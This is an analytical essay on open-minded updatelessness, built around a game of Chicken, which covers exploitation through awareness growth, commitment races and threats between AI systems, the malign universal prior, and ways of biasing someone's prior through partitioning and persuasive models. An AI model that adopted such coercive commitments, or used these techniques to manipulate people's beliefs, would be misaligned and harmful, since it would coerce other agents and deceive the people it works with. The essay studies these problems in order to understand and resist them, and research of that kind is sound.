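If she would dare in all three cases, the normal predictor swerves, and she never learns that crazy predictors are possible. If she would dare in the first two but swerve in the third, the normal predictor dares, knowing that this will make her aware of the crazy type and that she will then swerve. She gets −1, whereas a closed-minded driver would have gotten 0 because the same predictor would have swerved.

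The predictor has to forecast the other driver's reaction well, though it never has to claim to be crazy. If the payoffs are the same for both drivers, and the predictor loses 1 by swerving and 10 in a crash, it should dare only if it is more than 90 percent sure that she will give way. It has to know that she is open-minded and have a fair idea of how she sets her priors.

Macé and colleagues define the weakness in general terms. An agent is awareness growth-exploitable if, for some priors and some type of adversary, two conditions hold:

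1. The adversary's best policy makes the agent aware of something new.
2. Against that adversary, the policies the agent now considers best have a strictly lower expected value than the ones it considered best before, with both values calculated from its new beliefs.

Alice meets both conditions when her reconstructed p(C) is above 1/10. The normal predictor does best by daring, which makes her aware of the crazy type. Her new policy then gets −1 against the normal predictor, where her old one would have got 0. The second condition concerns only her payoff against the exploiter, so an agent can be exploitable by this definition and still do better overall than one that isn't.

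### Why she can't be both optimal and unexploitable

Macé and colleagues formulate two open-minded rules. Under the ex ante optimal rule, which the open-minded Alice has followed so far, the agent switches to the policy that is best according to its revised prior, among those consistent with its past actions. Under the unexploitable rule, the agent does the same unless the switch would make it exploitable. In that case, it may follow only policies it found acceptable before its awareness grew.

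Suppose Alice decides that she should have given the crazy type 30 percent.

| Alice's policy | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve when dared | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Always dare | 0 | −10 | −3 |

Under the ex ante optimal rule, she should swerve, because −1 is better than −3. Under the unexploitable rule, she should dare, because swerving would let the normal predictor take a unit from her. She can't follow both rules, because after a dare she makes only one move and doesn't know which type she faces. Choosing randomly between the two moves would ease the dilemma, but with a downside. At 5 percent, she should dare under both rules. The rules conflict when an adversary can reveal something that changes the agent's view of the best policy, and the change hurts the agent against that adversary but is right on average across every case the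 agent might have been in.

Macé and colleagues prefer the ex ante optimal rule, and think the unexploitable rule puts too much weight on avoiding exploitation. If Alice endorses her revised prior and won't follow a policy that is worse by that prior, she has to accept being exploited sometimes. The unexploitable rule would make her crash into every crazy predictor she met, though she estimates that nearly a third of predictors are crazy.

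A fully closed-minded agent may also find that its original plan is impossible. For example, someone who plans a move in a board game and then discovers a rule against it can't carry out the plan. Macé and colleagues suggest that such an agent could follow the closest plan still available, or become open-minded in that case.

They also consider when an open-minded agent might want to close its mind for good. It might do so to save computation, because it fears that staying open will lead it to beliefs or preferences it doesn't now endorse, or because other agents respond better to a fixed policy, which they may find easier to simulate. Once Alice is aware of the crazy type, she gains nothing by closing her mind in this game, even though a normal predictor would swerve for her if it knew her mind was closed. If p(C) is below 1/10, she will dare anyway, and if it is above 1/10, she would rather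 swerve.

A commenter on the post argued that in the usual version of Chicken, any way of taking back a commitment gives up value, and that if Alice knows her model of the other driver may be wrong, she should allow for that from the start. The authors agreed that she should reserve some probability for all her specific hypotheses being wrong, and that this could save her from some bad commitments. But it doesn't tell her whether to judge her plan by her old, less aware prior or by the new one once the crazy type has occurred to her.

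### What a wrong reconstruction costs

The argument for the ex ante optimal rule depends on Alice's reconstructed probability being roughly right. Suppose that 2 percent of predictors are crazy, but Alice decides her prior should have been 50 percent. She calculates that she would lose 5 on average by daring, so she swerves and loses 1. She would really have lost only 0.2 on average by daring, so she loses an extra 0.8 per game while believing she is 4 better off. Normal and crazy predictors both dare against a driver whose policy is to swerve, so 49 out of every 50 predictors she gives way to are normal and would have swerved if her policy had been to dare.

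Alice could reach 50 percent innocently, by giving equal weight to each type on her list, but a counterparty can exploit that habit too by influencing how she lists them. A popular rule for awareness growth, called reverse Bayesianism, doesn't help her either. Under this rule, when an agent learns of a new possibility, the relative probabilities of the old ones should stay the same. If the agent thought one of two mutually exclusive possibilities was twice as likely as the other, it should still think so. But the rule doesn't directly limit the probability of the new possibility, and Alice began with only one type on her list, so she can give the crazy type any probability from 0 to 100 percent without breaking it. Macé and colleagues also cite philosophers who deny that the rule holds in general, because becoming aware of something new can affect how likely the old possibilities are relative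 to each other.

She can also make the opposite mistake and underestimate how many predictors are crazy. If 30 percent are crazy and she thinks only 5 percent are, she dares and loses 3 on average, when she could have lost only 1 by swerving. Swerving needlessly never loses her more than 1, whereas daring when every predictor is crazy loses her 9 more than swerving would. Because of this difference, a counterparty who wants her to swerve only has to stop her from being confident that crazy predictors are rare, not convince her that they are common. If Alice thinks the true figure is equally likely to be 2 percent or 30 percent, her average estimate is 16 percent, so she swerves.

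A counterparty can also win a concession by making the crash worse, without changing the agent's beliefs about anyone's character. If she would lose 10 in a crash, the 2 percent of predictors who really are crazy don't justify giving way. If she would lose 100, they do, because daring then means an average loss of 2.

Someone who merely describes a new possibility risks nothing, whereas Alice's predictor will crash if it has misjudged her. Demski's Lizard World, which rewards visitors who refuse Omega, can sway even an agent that gives it a probability of only 1 percent, provided the reward exceeds 99 × $4,950, or about $490,000. A storyteller can name that figure as easily as any other. Demski points out that agents need broad priors in order to learn, and that such priors give many strange worlds a probability that isn't negligible. He asks whether an agent could justify mostly ignoring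 worlds like this one because they are "too greedy", meaning that they would have too much influence over what the agent does everywhere else. He leaves this as an open problem. A solution would give the agent a principled reason to discount such hypotheses, which would help against storytellers and perhaps against drivers who threaten enormous crashes.

### Commitment races

So far the crazy predictors have already existed, and the normal one has only made Alice think of them. An agent may also have a reason to become crazy. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes how agents can end up competing to commit themselves as early as possible, sometimes with disastrous results. He has in mind "consequentialists", who choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care whether their present options result from someone's past malice. They give in to credible threats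 unless they have a reputation to protect, and they make threats whenever they expect the victim to give in.

If two agents play Chicken, the first to throw out its steering wheel wins. If they are dividing a pie, the first to commit to a large share leaves the other to choose between the remainder and nothing. *The Commitment Races problem* treats each agent as having its own timeline, along which it learns about the others and makes choices, so the first to commit need not be the earlier by the clock. An agent gives way to whatever commitments it has learned of by the time it chooses, so it can lose the race by thinking about its opponent before settling its own policy.

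Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so an agent racing to commit before others do might want to become updateless early, before it has thought of everything that matters. Macé and colleagues developed open-minded updatelessness with this danger in mind. They worry that early artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most of what people can) might commit hastily, without considering, say, a view of fairness that its bargaining partners turn out to hold.

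Kokotajlo argues that even a clever agent may fail to see the danger and choose a wiser commitment, because the pressure to commit early acts on it while it is still ignorant. All the agents would do better if everyone learned more before committing, but each gains by committing a little sooner than the rest. He recalls a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks the reader to imagine that she could have bound herself to the threat. Software may be able to bind itself this way by altering its own code.

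In Kokotajlo's main example, two AI systems each resolve to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them, but they draw the line between a bully and a reasonable bargainer in different places. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose the two are dividing 100 units, and one of them has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives about 67 to the one that could use everything and 33 to the other. If each has committed to the solution that favours it, their claims add up to 117, and each regards the other's claim as bullying. In Kokotajlo's example, the two systems meet years later and are locked into war.

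The problem was still open in 2026. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, a plan for research on preventing conflict between AI systems, describes two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of some resource. If neither can immediately verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand, for a total of 120 percent. Each could promise to back down on discovering an incompatible commitment, but an AI might reason that others would exploit this promise by making high demands, and so stay committed. The same reasoning favours a closed mind in Chicken, and if both AIs follow it here, they end up in conflict.

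### Kokotajlo's objection to open-minded updatelessness

In the discussion under the post on open-minded updatelessness, Kokotajlo called the idea of reconstructed priors "fishy". He doubted that an agent could cleanly separate what it had learned by observation from what it had learned by pure reasoning. Even if it could discard the first and keep the second, he thought this would deal only with the part of the problem that comes from observation, and that commitment races would start again over what agents worked out by reasoning.

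The reply asked what exactly would start again, and guessed that he was worried about logical questions. An agent might hear of a mathematical claim and its proof at the same moment, and nobody knows how to say what probability it should have given the claim beforehand. The reply agreed that this was a problem, but for every theory that needs prior probabilities for logical claims, not especially for the one it defended.

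Kokotajlo considered a different case, in which every agent follows the policy that is best by its reconstructed prior, and revises that prior whenever it learns of a strategy it hadn't considered. An agent can then influence the others' priors by doing something crazy that they didn't expect, which can lead them to give that kind of behaviour a substantial probability. Some agents will realise this and commit themselves to crazy strategies that reward others for complying and punish them for refusing. When the others find out, they will revise their priors, conclude that the best commitment would have been to comply, and comply. Kokotajlo said that this simply was the commitment races problem.

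He granted that a reconstructed prior might be harder to influence than ordinary beliefs. If an agent's prior already allows for some behaviour, seeing it happen won't lead the agent to revise the prior. He wanted someone to work out how much of the problem this removes. In Alice's case, that depends on the probability she gave crazy predictors when she considered them. If it was 5 percent, another dare won't change what she does. If it was 50 percent, every later normal predictor can dare her and collect without teaching her anything.

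The reply was that this kind of exploitation had already been discussed, and that it wasn't clear what was wrong with it. If Alice had known from the beginning that some predictors might be crazy, she would have wanted to swerve when dared, and normal predictors would have taken advantage of that. She was therefore no worse off than if she had been fully aware all along.

Kokotajlo asked how this differed from ordinary exploitation, in which someone discovers that you give in to threats and threatens you, and you give in and wish you had never been born. In that case too, if you had known from the start that the threat was coming, you would have wanted to give in. As he understood the proposal, agents should ignore changes of belief that count as "updates" and act on those that count as "awareness growth". On that reading, a bully could get what he wanted by making his victim aware of the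 threat. Kokotajlo still thought it plausible that ignoring updates from observation would make the races less severe, though he couldn't say exactly why.

The authors answered that they meant an Alice who knew from the start that the other driver might be crazy, not one who was sure it would dare. They asked him whether he objected to her swerving even when she was fully aware from the outset, or only after her awareness had grown. The first objection seemed to imply that she should never swerve, however many crazy predictors there were. They saw no reason for the second, since she would be acting on exactly the same prior. They said the rule lets an agent that feels pressed to commit early do so and keep thinking, without being stuck forever with its ignorant first prior. Acting on awareness growth also differs from acting on updates because it gives other agents an incentive to make you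 aware only of things you would have wanted to know ex ante.

### When the counterparty creates the possibility it reveals

The paper's reply works well for a possibility that exists whatever Alice does. If 30 percent of predictors are crazy for reasons unrelated to her, she is better off knowing it, even though the normal predictor that made her aware did so for its own benefit. Her new policy leaves her 1 worse off against each normal predictor and 9 better off against each crazy one, so she gains an average of 2 per game.

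Kokotajlo's agents are crazy for a different reason. They commit themselves because they expect others to give way. Suppose that 2 percent of predictors would dare unconditionally whatever Alice's policy was. Another 40 percent can foresee her policy and will make themselves dare unconditionally if they foresee that she will give way. Alice is open-minded, so they do. She discovers that 42 percent of predictors now dare unconditionally and calculates that a policy of always daring would give her an expected loss of 10 × 0.42 = 4.2. But she should have had that policy, because the 40 percent would then have left themselves unchanged and swerved, and her expected loss would have been only 0.2.

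The error is to treat 42 percent as a fixed fact about the world, when it depends on the policy Alice is evaluating. Macé and colleagues' formula avoids this error if she applies it carefully, because it weights each outcome by its probability supposing the agent follows that policy. The altered predictors also don't meet their definition of crazy, which requires a predictor to dare regardless of Alice's policy. They respond to her policy as normal predictors do, but at an earlier stage. A fully aware Alice would have wanted to know about them so that she could hold firm. Macé and colleagues' reply therefore survives in this case, provided that her reconstruction covers why the crazy predictors exist as well as how many there are.

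It is harder to defend when the counterparty commits itself without being able to foresee what Alice or anyone else will do. A driver in that position can always limit its loss to 1 by swerving. If it commits itself to daring instead, it loses nothing when the other driver gives way and 10 when the other driver doesn't. The commitment is therefore worth making only if more than 90 percent of the drivers it will meet give way. At 95 percent its average loss is 0.5, and at 80 percent it is 2.

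A driver that has bound itself in this way counts as crazy, since nothing in Alice's policy can now change what it does. If there are enough such drivers, her best policy is to swerve, and she would have wanted to know about them ex ante. Yet they exist only because so many drivers follow her rule. If enough of the others were stubborn, committing blindly wouldn't benefit a driver, but Alice's own stubbornness makes almost no difference to how many are. The reply to Kokotajlo shows that she is better off knowing about a threat than not knowing about it, but not that she is as well off as she would be if nobody had had a reason to create it. Kokotajlo's complaint seems to be about the second comparison.

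One answer is to refuse such threats on principle because of where they came from. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 essay (ASI is artificial superintelligence), discusses agents that turn themselves into the equivalent of a rock with an ultimatum, which is pointless to negotiate with. A commenter argues that refusing the rock's terms still makes sense, because the refusal is aimed at the agent's earlier decision to become a rock. An agent that expected refusal would have had no reason to become one. If unfair bargainers regularly turned themselves into rocks and hid the rocks' origins, other agents would learn to suspect every rock they met.

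The essay originally argued that agents can avoid the race by making fair commitments before they look at one another's. Its author later found what might be a fatal flaw in this argument, and now thinks commitment races may remain a serious problem. Suppose an agent adds an exception to its policy of refusal: it will yield to any agent that became a rock before it could have known about the exception. The exception saves the agent from a pointless disaster whenever it meets such a rock, and it can't encourage anyone to become one, because those rocks didn't know about it. Each agent therefore does better by adding the exception. But then becoming a rock is a winning strategy for anyone who does it without knowing that it wins, like the driver who commits blind.

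The author also suggests a way refusal might still work. Even a simple agent that couldn't fully simulate Alice may be able to imagine some of the simpler reasoning behind her decisions, such as whether agents like her tend to give in. Its commitment would then depend partly on what she does, so refusing would do some good. To reconstruct her prior properly, Alice would have to estimate how many drivers would have committed themselves even if agents like her never gave in. She can't learn this from the dare itself, because a driver who was always crazy makes the same dare as one who became crazy in the hope that she would swerve.

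## Can a counterparty bias the prior by choosing how possibilities are described?

Alice needs to know how common crazy drivers were at time 0. She can't learn this from the dare she has just seen, so she has to use some rule for setting priors. Any such rule starts from a description of the possibilities, so a counterparty can shift the result by influencing how she divides up, words or interprets what she knows, without changing any fact about drivers or telling her anything false. In the game of Chicken, she gives way if the figure is above 1/10, and small changes in the description can raise it above that threshold.

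### Counting the cases

The principle of indifference gives every case on a list the same probability if the agent knows nothing that favours one over another. If "crazy" is one of nine types of driver on Alice's list, it gets about 11 percent and she swerves, but if it is one of eleven, it gets about 9 percent and she dares. The two extra types needn't have anything to do with craziness. Someone may just have split both the cautious and the calculating drivers into young and old.

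A counterparty who wants Alice to swerve would do better to split the crazy type, which is easy because it already includes blunderers, bad predictors and drivers who enjoy crashing. If Alice lists these separately beside a single normal type, crazy drivers get 75 percent of the prior. She would need to think of 27 kinds of normal driver to bring that back down to 10 percent.

Every distinction on such lists is real, though Alice could complain that the lists are arbitrary. To say which distinctions deserve separate entries, she would need some idea of how common each kind of driver is, and if she had that, she wouldn't be relying on indifference.

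### How far people follow the list

People's estimates also depend on how someone has divided up the possibilities, which psychologists call partition dependence. Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, produced the effect by rewording a question. When they asked University of Chicago undergraduates for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the following week, the median answer was 30 percent. When they asked for the probability that the week's highest temperature would occur on Sunday, it was 15 percent. The event is the same, but the first wording suggests two cases (Sunday is hottest or it isn't) and the second suggests seven, one for each day. Fox and Rottenstreich found that people's estimates are biased towards an even split over the cases they have in mind, which the paper calls the "ignorance prior".

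Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, tested whether expertise removes the bias. One of their studies used members of the Decision Analysis Society, whose profession includes eliciting probabilities from other people. The members estimated how large the society would be in five years by dividing 100 percent among five ranges. For half of them, "more than 1,000" was a single range. The other half had four separate ranges above 1,000. In another study, MBA students with training in probability estimated where two stock indexes would close at the end of the year. They knew the NASDAQ fairly well and the Jakarta index hardly at all. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb (2005), in *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice*, give the median answers:

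| Event | Median when it was one range | Median when it was several ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Society has more than 1,000 members | 12% (one of five) | 27% (four of five) |
| NASDAQ closes at 4,000 or below | 25% (one of four) | 50% (three of four) |
| Jakarta index closes at 4,000 or below | 25% (one of four) | 75% (three of four) |

For the Jakarta index, the students simply reported the even split. Knowledge weakened the effect but didn't remove it.

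We can estimate the strength of this effect by treating each answer as a weighted average of the even split and the person's own opinion. The even split then gets a weight of 100 percent for the Jakarta index, 50 percent for the NASDAQ and 25 percent for the decision analysts. This is crude, since the figures are medians from different groups, but it gives an idea of how much a list could change Alice's answer. Suppose she is as careful as the decision analysts and her own opinion is that 5 percent of drivers are crazy. If she is asked to divide 100 percent between "normal" and "crazy", she gives crazy 0.25 × 50 + 0.75 × 5 = 16.25 percent and swerves. If crazy is one of five types, she gives it 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 5 = 8.75 percent and dares.

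To get this effect, a counterparty has to get Alice to give each kind of crazy driver its own entry, perhaps by handing her a form to fill in. Just mentioning more examples isn't enough. When Fox and Clemen asked for the probability that the next top-ranked business school would be one other than Wharton, naming Chicago, Harvard, Kellogg and Stanford in the description made no difference. The total probability rose only when people had to judge each school separately.

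The evidence has weakened somewhat since. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of Fox and Rottenstreich's studies with 603 Americans recruited online. The Sunday question gave medians of about 24 and 15 percent, so the gap shrank from 15 points to 9. In another study, participants learned that a company would make offers to 10 of its 100 job applicants, read part of a recommendation letter, and estimated the chance that an applicant would get an offer. The medians were 70 percent with the two-case wording and 50 percent with the wording that brought the other applicants to mind, compared with 40 and 23 percent in the original study. But Ding and Feldman found no reliable difference for a question about which of thirty large companies' shares would rise most in a day.

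Ding and Feldman's replication also found no effect on choices. In the original study, people chose between $10 for certain and $50 if a particular company's shares rose more than those of the other 29. There, 23 percent took the bet with the two-case wording and 11 percent with the other wording. In the replication, the figures were 21 and 24 percent. Choices matter for Alice because she has to act on her estimate rather than report it. However, Fox and Rottenstreich paid some participants according to their choices, while Ding and Feldman paid everyone a flat fee, so the replication is weaker evidence about decisions with money at stake. Caltech's *Psychology Influences Markets* describes research by Ulrich Sonnemann, Colin Camerer, Craig Fox and Thomas Langer, who found partition dependence in laboratory markets, in markets among traders at major financial institutions, and in nine years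 of horse-racing data.

Giving a range instead of a single figure may not avoid the problem for Alice. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two studies in which untrained people's lower and upper probabilities also depended on the partition.

### Keeping the old proportions

Reverse Bayesianism, which keeps the relative probabilities of old possibilities fixed when new ones are added, doesn't fully protect an agent's existing prior. The agent still has to choose a weight for each new possibility, and a counterparty can introduce several in turn. Suppose Alice gives normal drivers 95 percent and the one kind of crazy driver she knows of 5 percent. She hears of another crazy kind, gives it 3 percent and scales the others down in proportion, which brings the crazy total to 7.9 percent. After one more kind at 3 percent, the total is 10.6 percent and she swerves,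 even though she has kept every old ratio the same.

A more serious problem with the rule is that it is often unclear which ratios to keep. *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?* (Pettigrew 2022) discusses an example from the philosopher Anna Mahtani. You are staying with your friend Bob, who rents his flat, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You give a probability of one half to the landlord and one half to Bob. Since Bob is the only tenant you have thought of, you also give one half to the singer being a tenant. Then you realise there may be another tenant. If "landlord", "tenant" and "Bob" must all keep their old ratios, Bob must still be exactly as likely as a tenant, which leaves the other tenant with a probability of zero.

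You have to give up one of the ratios, and your choice changes the landlord's probability. If you keep landlord and tenant equally likely, the landlord stays at one half and the two tenants share the other half. If you keep the landlord and Bob equally likely and think the other tenant is just as likely, each of the three gets one third. Someone who wants you to suspect the landlord less would encourage you to think in terms of people rather than roles.

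Pettigrew's own example has no overlapping categories. You have no idea about your friend Jan's politics, so you give liberal, centrist and conservative one third each. You then learn that there are two kinds of liberal, ordoliberals and classical liberals. You still don't know how common each view is, so you might give each of the four positions one quarter, which raises the probability that Jan is some kind of liberal to one half. Pettigrew thinks this is reasonable because you would have set your priors this way had you known of all four positions from the start. Macé and colleagues tell an open-minded agent to set its priors in almost exactly this way. If you do, a counterparty can make you think Jan is more likely to be liberal just by telling you that there are two kinds of liberal.

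Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson object that a new possibility can affect the relative likelihood of the old ones, as Macé and colleagues note. Suppose Alice thinks that a driver who swerves is equally likely to be timid or calculating. If it then occurs to her that calculating drivers might sometimes crash on purpose to build a reputation, she may reasonably conclude that a driver who swerves is more likely to be timid. In that case, keeping the old ratio would be a mistake, and a counterparty who suggested the new possibility would have changed the relative probabilities of possibilities she already had in mind.

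Pettigrew then asks whether any other rule could replace reverse Bayesianism. He takes six arguments for ordinary updating on evidence and applies them to awareness growth. Some support no constraint, others a fairly modest one, and others one so strict that he finds it implausible. He concludes that rationality limits our response to a new possibility much less than our response to new evidence. If he is right, an agent can let a counterparty's suggested description change its prior substantially without making any identifiable error.

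Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) show in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* that this freedom can do lasting damage. They study agents that accept new statistical hypotheses from outside while data keep coming in. An ordinary Bayesian with finitely many hypotheses, one of them true, is practically certain to converge on the truth. But an open-minded one may never converge, even after adding the true hypothesis to its list, if it keeps receiving false hypotheses that someone has fitted to the data so far. A counterparty could supply these deliberately, though Sterkenburg and de Heide don't assume malice. In their remedy, the agent draws the prior for each new hypothesis from a limited reserve that it set aside for ideas it hadn't yet had. It also gives the hypothesis no credit for fitting old data, treating it as having predicted those data exactly as well as the agent itself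 did. If Alice had reserved 4 percent at the start, no number of newly described crazy drivers could take her from 5 percent to more than 9.

### What counts as simple

A prior based on simplicity doesn't reward splitting in the same way. It usually gives a hypothesis a weight proportional to 2^−L, where L is the number of bits needed to write the hypothesis down. If "crazy" is split into two kinds, each description needs one more bit to say which kind it is, so each kind gets half the original weight and the total is unchanged.

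The description lengths, however, depend on the language. If describing a crazy driver takes three more bits than describing a normal one, the two types are weighted 1 to 8, so crazy drivers get a probability of 1/9 and Alice swerves. If it takes four more bits, they get 1/17 and she dares. A counterparty whose vocabulary has a short term for the crazy type can therefore make Alice swerve by getting her to adopt that vocabulary.

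Alice's prior also depends on whether she describes only the drivers' programs or their whole histories, including the evolution or engineering that produced them. "Always dare" is about the shortest program a driver could run, whereas a normal predictor has to model Alice and work out its best reply, so the crazy type is simpler and gets more than half the weight when she compares programs. The normal type may get more weight when she compares whole histories, since most processes that produce drivers will weed out those that crash.

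The most ambitious simplicity prior is the universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. It covers every computer program that could have produced the agent's observations and gives shorter programs more weight. Switching to another programming language changes each program's length by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a translator between the two languages. This difference is usually considered harmless because enough data will eventually outweigh it. Sterkenburg and de Heide mention similar results for priors in general, which show that people who agree on what is possible tend to end up with the same opinions. But an updateless agent keeps comparing its policies by the weights it had before the data, so a ten-bit difference that data could soon outweigh for a forecaster remains a factor of about a thousand in the agent's calculations.

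In 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that the universal prior may be "malign", meaning that agents inside some of its hypotheses could manipulate it. Some short programs describe universes with simple laws, and intelligent beings may evolve in some of them. Those beings could work out that reasoners elsewhere base important decisions on the universal prior. They can't reach these reasoners, but they can write a string of data in an easily specified place in their own universe. A short program that runs their universe and reads the string is then one of the reasoner's hypotheses. The beings make the string match what the reasoner has seen so far, then make it depart from the truth where a false prediction would benefit them.

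This program competes with the one that describes the reasoner's real universe and specifies where in it the reasoner's observations occur. Specifying that location may take many bits, because nothing distinguishes the place where a particular camera happens to be. The beings can choose a place that takes few bits to specify and concentrate on the reasoners whose decisions matter most. If this saves enough bits, their program gets more weight in the prior than the one describing the real universe.

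Critics mainly object that no real agent reasons like this. Nobody can compute the universal prior, and a practical approximation would have to avoid hypotheses that require enormous computation, such as those that simulate a civilisation which then simulates the reasoner. If a prior penalises running time as well as program length, these hypotheses lose most of their weight. The argument also depends on comparing two program lengths that nobody knows how to estimate. These objections seem strong against the idea that such beings will control an actual machine's predictions. They are weaker if an agent only reasons about its hypotheses in words, as Alice does, instead of running them. She doesn't need to simulate anybody to take seriously the thought that someone in another universe may be manipulating her, and a counterparty can suggest that thought to her.

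### Supplying an interpretation

To reconstruct her prior, Alice can also use what she knew before time 0, such as records of how earlier drivers behaved. A counterparty may then offer to interpret those records for her. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) analyses this kind of persuasion, assuming that both sides have the same data. After seeing the data, the persuader proposes a model, which specifies how likely the data would be in each possible state of the world. The listener adopts the model if, given the listener's prior, it makes the data at least as probable as the listener's default model does. The listener then updates by Bayes' rule as if the adopted model were true.

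In their opening example, an entrepreneur's first two startups failed and the next three succeeded. An investor initially considers every success rate from 0 to 100 percent equally likely and assumes, correctly, that the rate never changed. The investor therefore estimates a 57 percent chance that the sixth startup will succeed. The persuader says that something changed after the second failure, so only the last three startups count, and the estimate rises to 80 percent. The investor accepts this false story because it gives the observed sequence a probability of 8.3 percent, compared with 1.7 percent if the rate never changed.

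The same method works on Alice. Suppose she met twenty drivers before time 0, and only the last was crazy. If she treats the rate of craziness as constant and uses the investor's starting assumption, she estimates it at 2/22, or 9 percent, and dares. A counterparty then suggests that the roads changed just before the last driver came along. If so, only that driver is relevant, and her estimate rises to 67 percent. Her records are also more than ten times as probable if the roads changed then as they are if the rate was constant (1/40 against 1/420).

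The comparison is unfair because the counterparty chose the date of the change after seeing the records, and it could have picked any of nineteen dates. If Alice averages over all of them, the hypothesis that the roads changed at some point fits the records only about 1.25 times better than the hypothesis that they never did. Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that listeners don't make this correction, and they point out that even social scientists find it hard to allow for hypotheses chosen after looking at the data.

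Fit does limit what a persuader can achieve. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's example, Pat is considering an actively managed fund that had high returns last year. He thinks 20 percent of such funds are good, and he will invest if he becomes at least 50 percent confident that this one is. Under his default model, good funds have high returns 75 percent of the time and bad ones 25 percent. The probability of high returns was therefore 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 35 percent, and he is now 0.15/0.35 = 43 percent confident that the fund is good.

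His broker would like to say that only good funds ever have high returns. But that would give last year's returns a probability of just 20 percent, so Pat would prefer his own model. To match its 35 percent, the broker has to admit that bad funds have high returns at least 18.75 percent of the time. If she also says that good ones always do, Pat's confidence rises to 0.20/0.35 = 57 percent, and he invests. She can't get him any higher. In general, a persuader can't raise the listener's belief in a state above

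prior probability of the state ÷ probability of the data under the default model.

The limit is loose when the listener's own model explains the data badly, so a persuader does best with surprising or very random data. More data can also help the persuader, because a long record offers more places to claim that something changed. When several persuaders compete, each has to offer a model that fits better than the others'. Models that fit well make the data unsurprising, so they don't move beliefs much and the listener ends up near the prior. Aina's *Tailored Stories* extends the theory to a persuader who can supply several interpretations of the signals a listener might receive, so that one is ready whichever signal arrives.

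All these results hold the prior fixed. The broker can interpret the fund's returns, but she can't tell Pat that good funds are more common than he thinks. Schwartzstein and Sunderam note that if a persuader could propose the prior as well as the model, she could induce any belief the listener was willing to entertain. A reconstructing agent is much closer to this case, because it is still working out its prior. Suppose Pat has no figures on funds in general and has to reconstruct his 20 percent. If the broker can get him to 25 percent, his own model takes him to 50 percent, and he invests without her having to interpret the returns. If she gets him to 50 percent, the limit disappears, and she can convince him that the fund is certainly good. A form with one box for "good" and one for "bad" might be enough to get him to 25 percent. If Pat followed the form's list only as much as the decision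 analysts followed theirs, his 20 percent would become 27.5.

Competition between persuaders doesn't protect such an agent either. It keeps Pat close to his prior, which is useful if the prior came from decades of fund returns. But an agent that took its prior from one of the persuaders would stay close to the prior that persuader supplied.

Barron and Fries (2024), in *Narrative Persuasion*, tested the theory in the laboratory. Participants acting as investors saw whether a fictional company had succeeded or failed in each of ten years. They knew that the company had changed its chief executive once during that time, and that its chance of success was constant under each executive but could differ between the two. Another participant, acting as an advisor, sent each investor a date for the change and a success rate for each executive. The investor then estimated the current chance of success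 and earned more for being accurate. Some advisors earned more if the investor's estimate was high, some if it was low, and some if it was accurate. The investor didn't know which kind of advisor had sent the message.

In one illustration, the company's true chance of success was 66 percent until the sixth year and 50 percent afterwards. An advisor who wants a high estimate could say that the change came after the third year, and that the rate rose from 33 to 72 percent. The investor is only trying to estimate the later rate, but the claimed date and earlier rate make 72 percent believable, because they let the advisor blame the early failures on somebody who has left.

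Advisors adjusted these extra details to fit the record, and investors moved further towards an advisor's figure when the story fitted better. In one version of the experiment, investors saw an advisor's story beside the process that had generated the data and had to choose which they thought was closer to the truth. They chose the advisor's story 49 percent of the time. When Barron and Fries gave advisors a rival story to beat, advisors facing a better-fitting rival sent stories that fitted better and exaggerated less, as the theory predicts. Investors sometimes preferred a story that fitted slightly worse.

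### Asking why one was told

A listener could respond by asking why the speaker chose to mention a possibility. Game theorists who study unawareness have built this question into their models. In Erkut Ozbay's model, a decision maker who hears about a new contingency from a better-informed announcer can adopt only beliefs under which the announcement was worth making. Emel Filiz-Ozbay applies a similar idea to insurance, where the insurer may know of risks the customer has never thought of. Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper model players who, as their awareness grows, try to make sense of what the others have already done, given what the others knew. Macé and colleagues use this formal framework for their Chicken game.

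A customer can sometimes learn about a risk from the terms of an insurance offer. Suppose an insurer offers to cover a $100 loss from a kind of flood that the customer has never heard of, for a premium of $10. The insurer makes money on average only if the chance of a flood is below 10 percent. The customer can therefore reject any list of possibilities or story that implies a 50 percent chance, even with no other information about floods.

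Alice can't learn as much from a normal predictor who tells her about crazy drivers. The predictor benefits if she swerves, whether crazy drivers make up 2 percent of all drivers or 30 percent, so it would tell her in either case. If she asks only which beliefs would make the announcement worthwhile, she could be misled, because it is worthwhile only if her estimate ends up above 1/10. She should ask instead whether the predictor would have kept quiet if crazy drivers were rare. If it would have told her anyway, the announcement is no evidence that they are common, and she should use the estimate she would have made if she had thought of them herself.

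She learns more if the predictor could have shown her something and didn't. Suppose it has accident records that she would trust, and it would show them if the share of crazy drivers in them were above 1/10. If it describes crazy drivers vividly and never produces the records, she can infer that the true figure is lower. She can be suspicious in the same way of a list with three kinds of crazy driver and one kind of normal driver, but there she can only guess what the predictor left out. She knows that accident records exist, so she can ask for them, but she can't ask about a type of driver she has never thought of.

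There is also some doubt whether an updateless agent may use such inferences. What a predictor says to Alice after time 0 is an observation, and her reconstructed prior should leave observations out. She can still account for the speaker's motives by choosing, from the standpoint of time 0, a policy for responding to interested parties who describe new possibilities. One such policy is to consider the possibilities they describe but ignore how they divide them up. She would then merge the three kinds of crazy driver into one before giving them any weight, although she would still have to decide how finely to divide the normal drivers.

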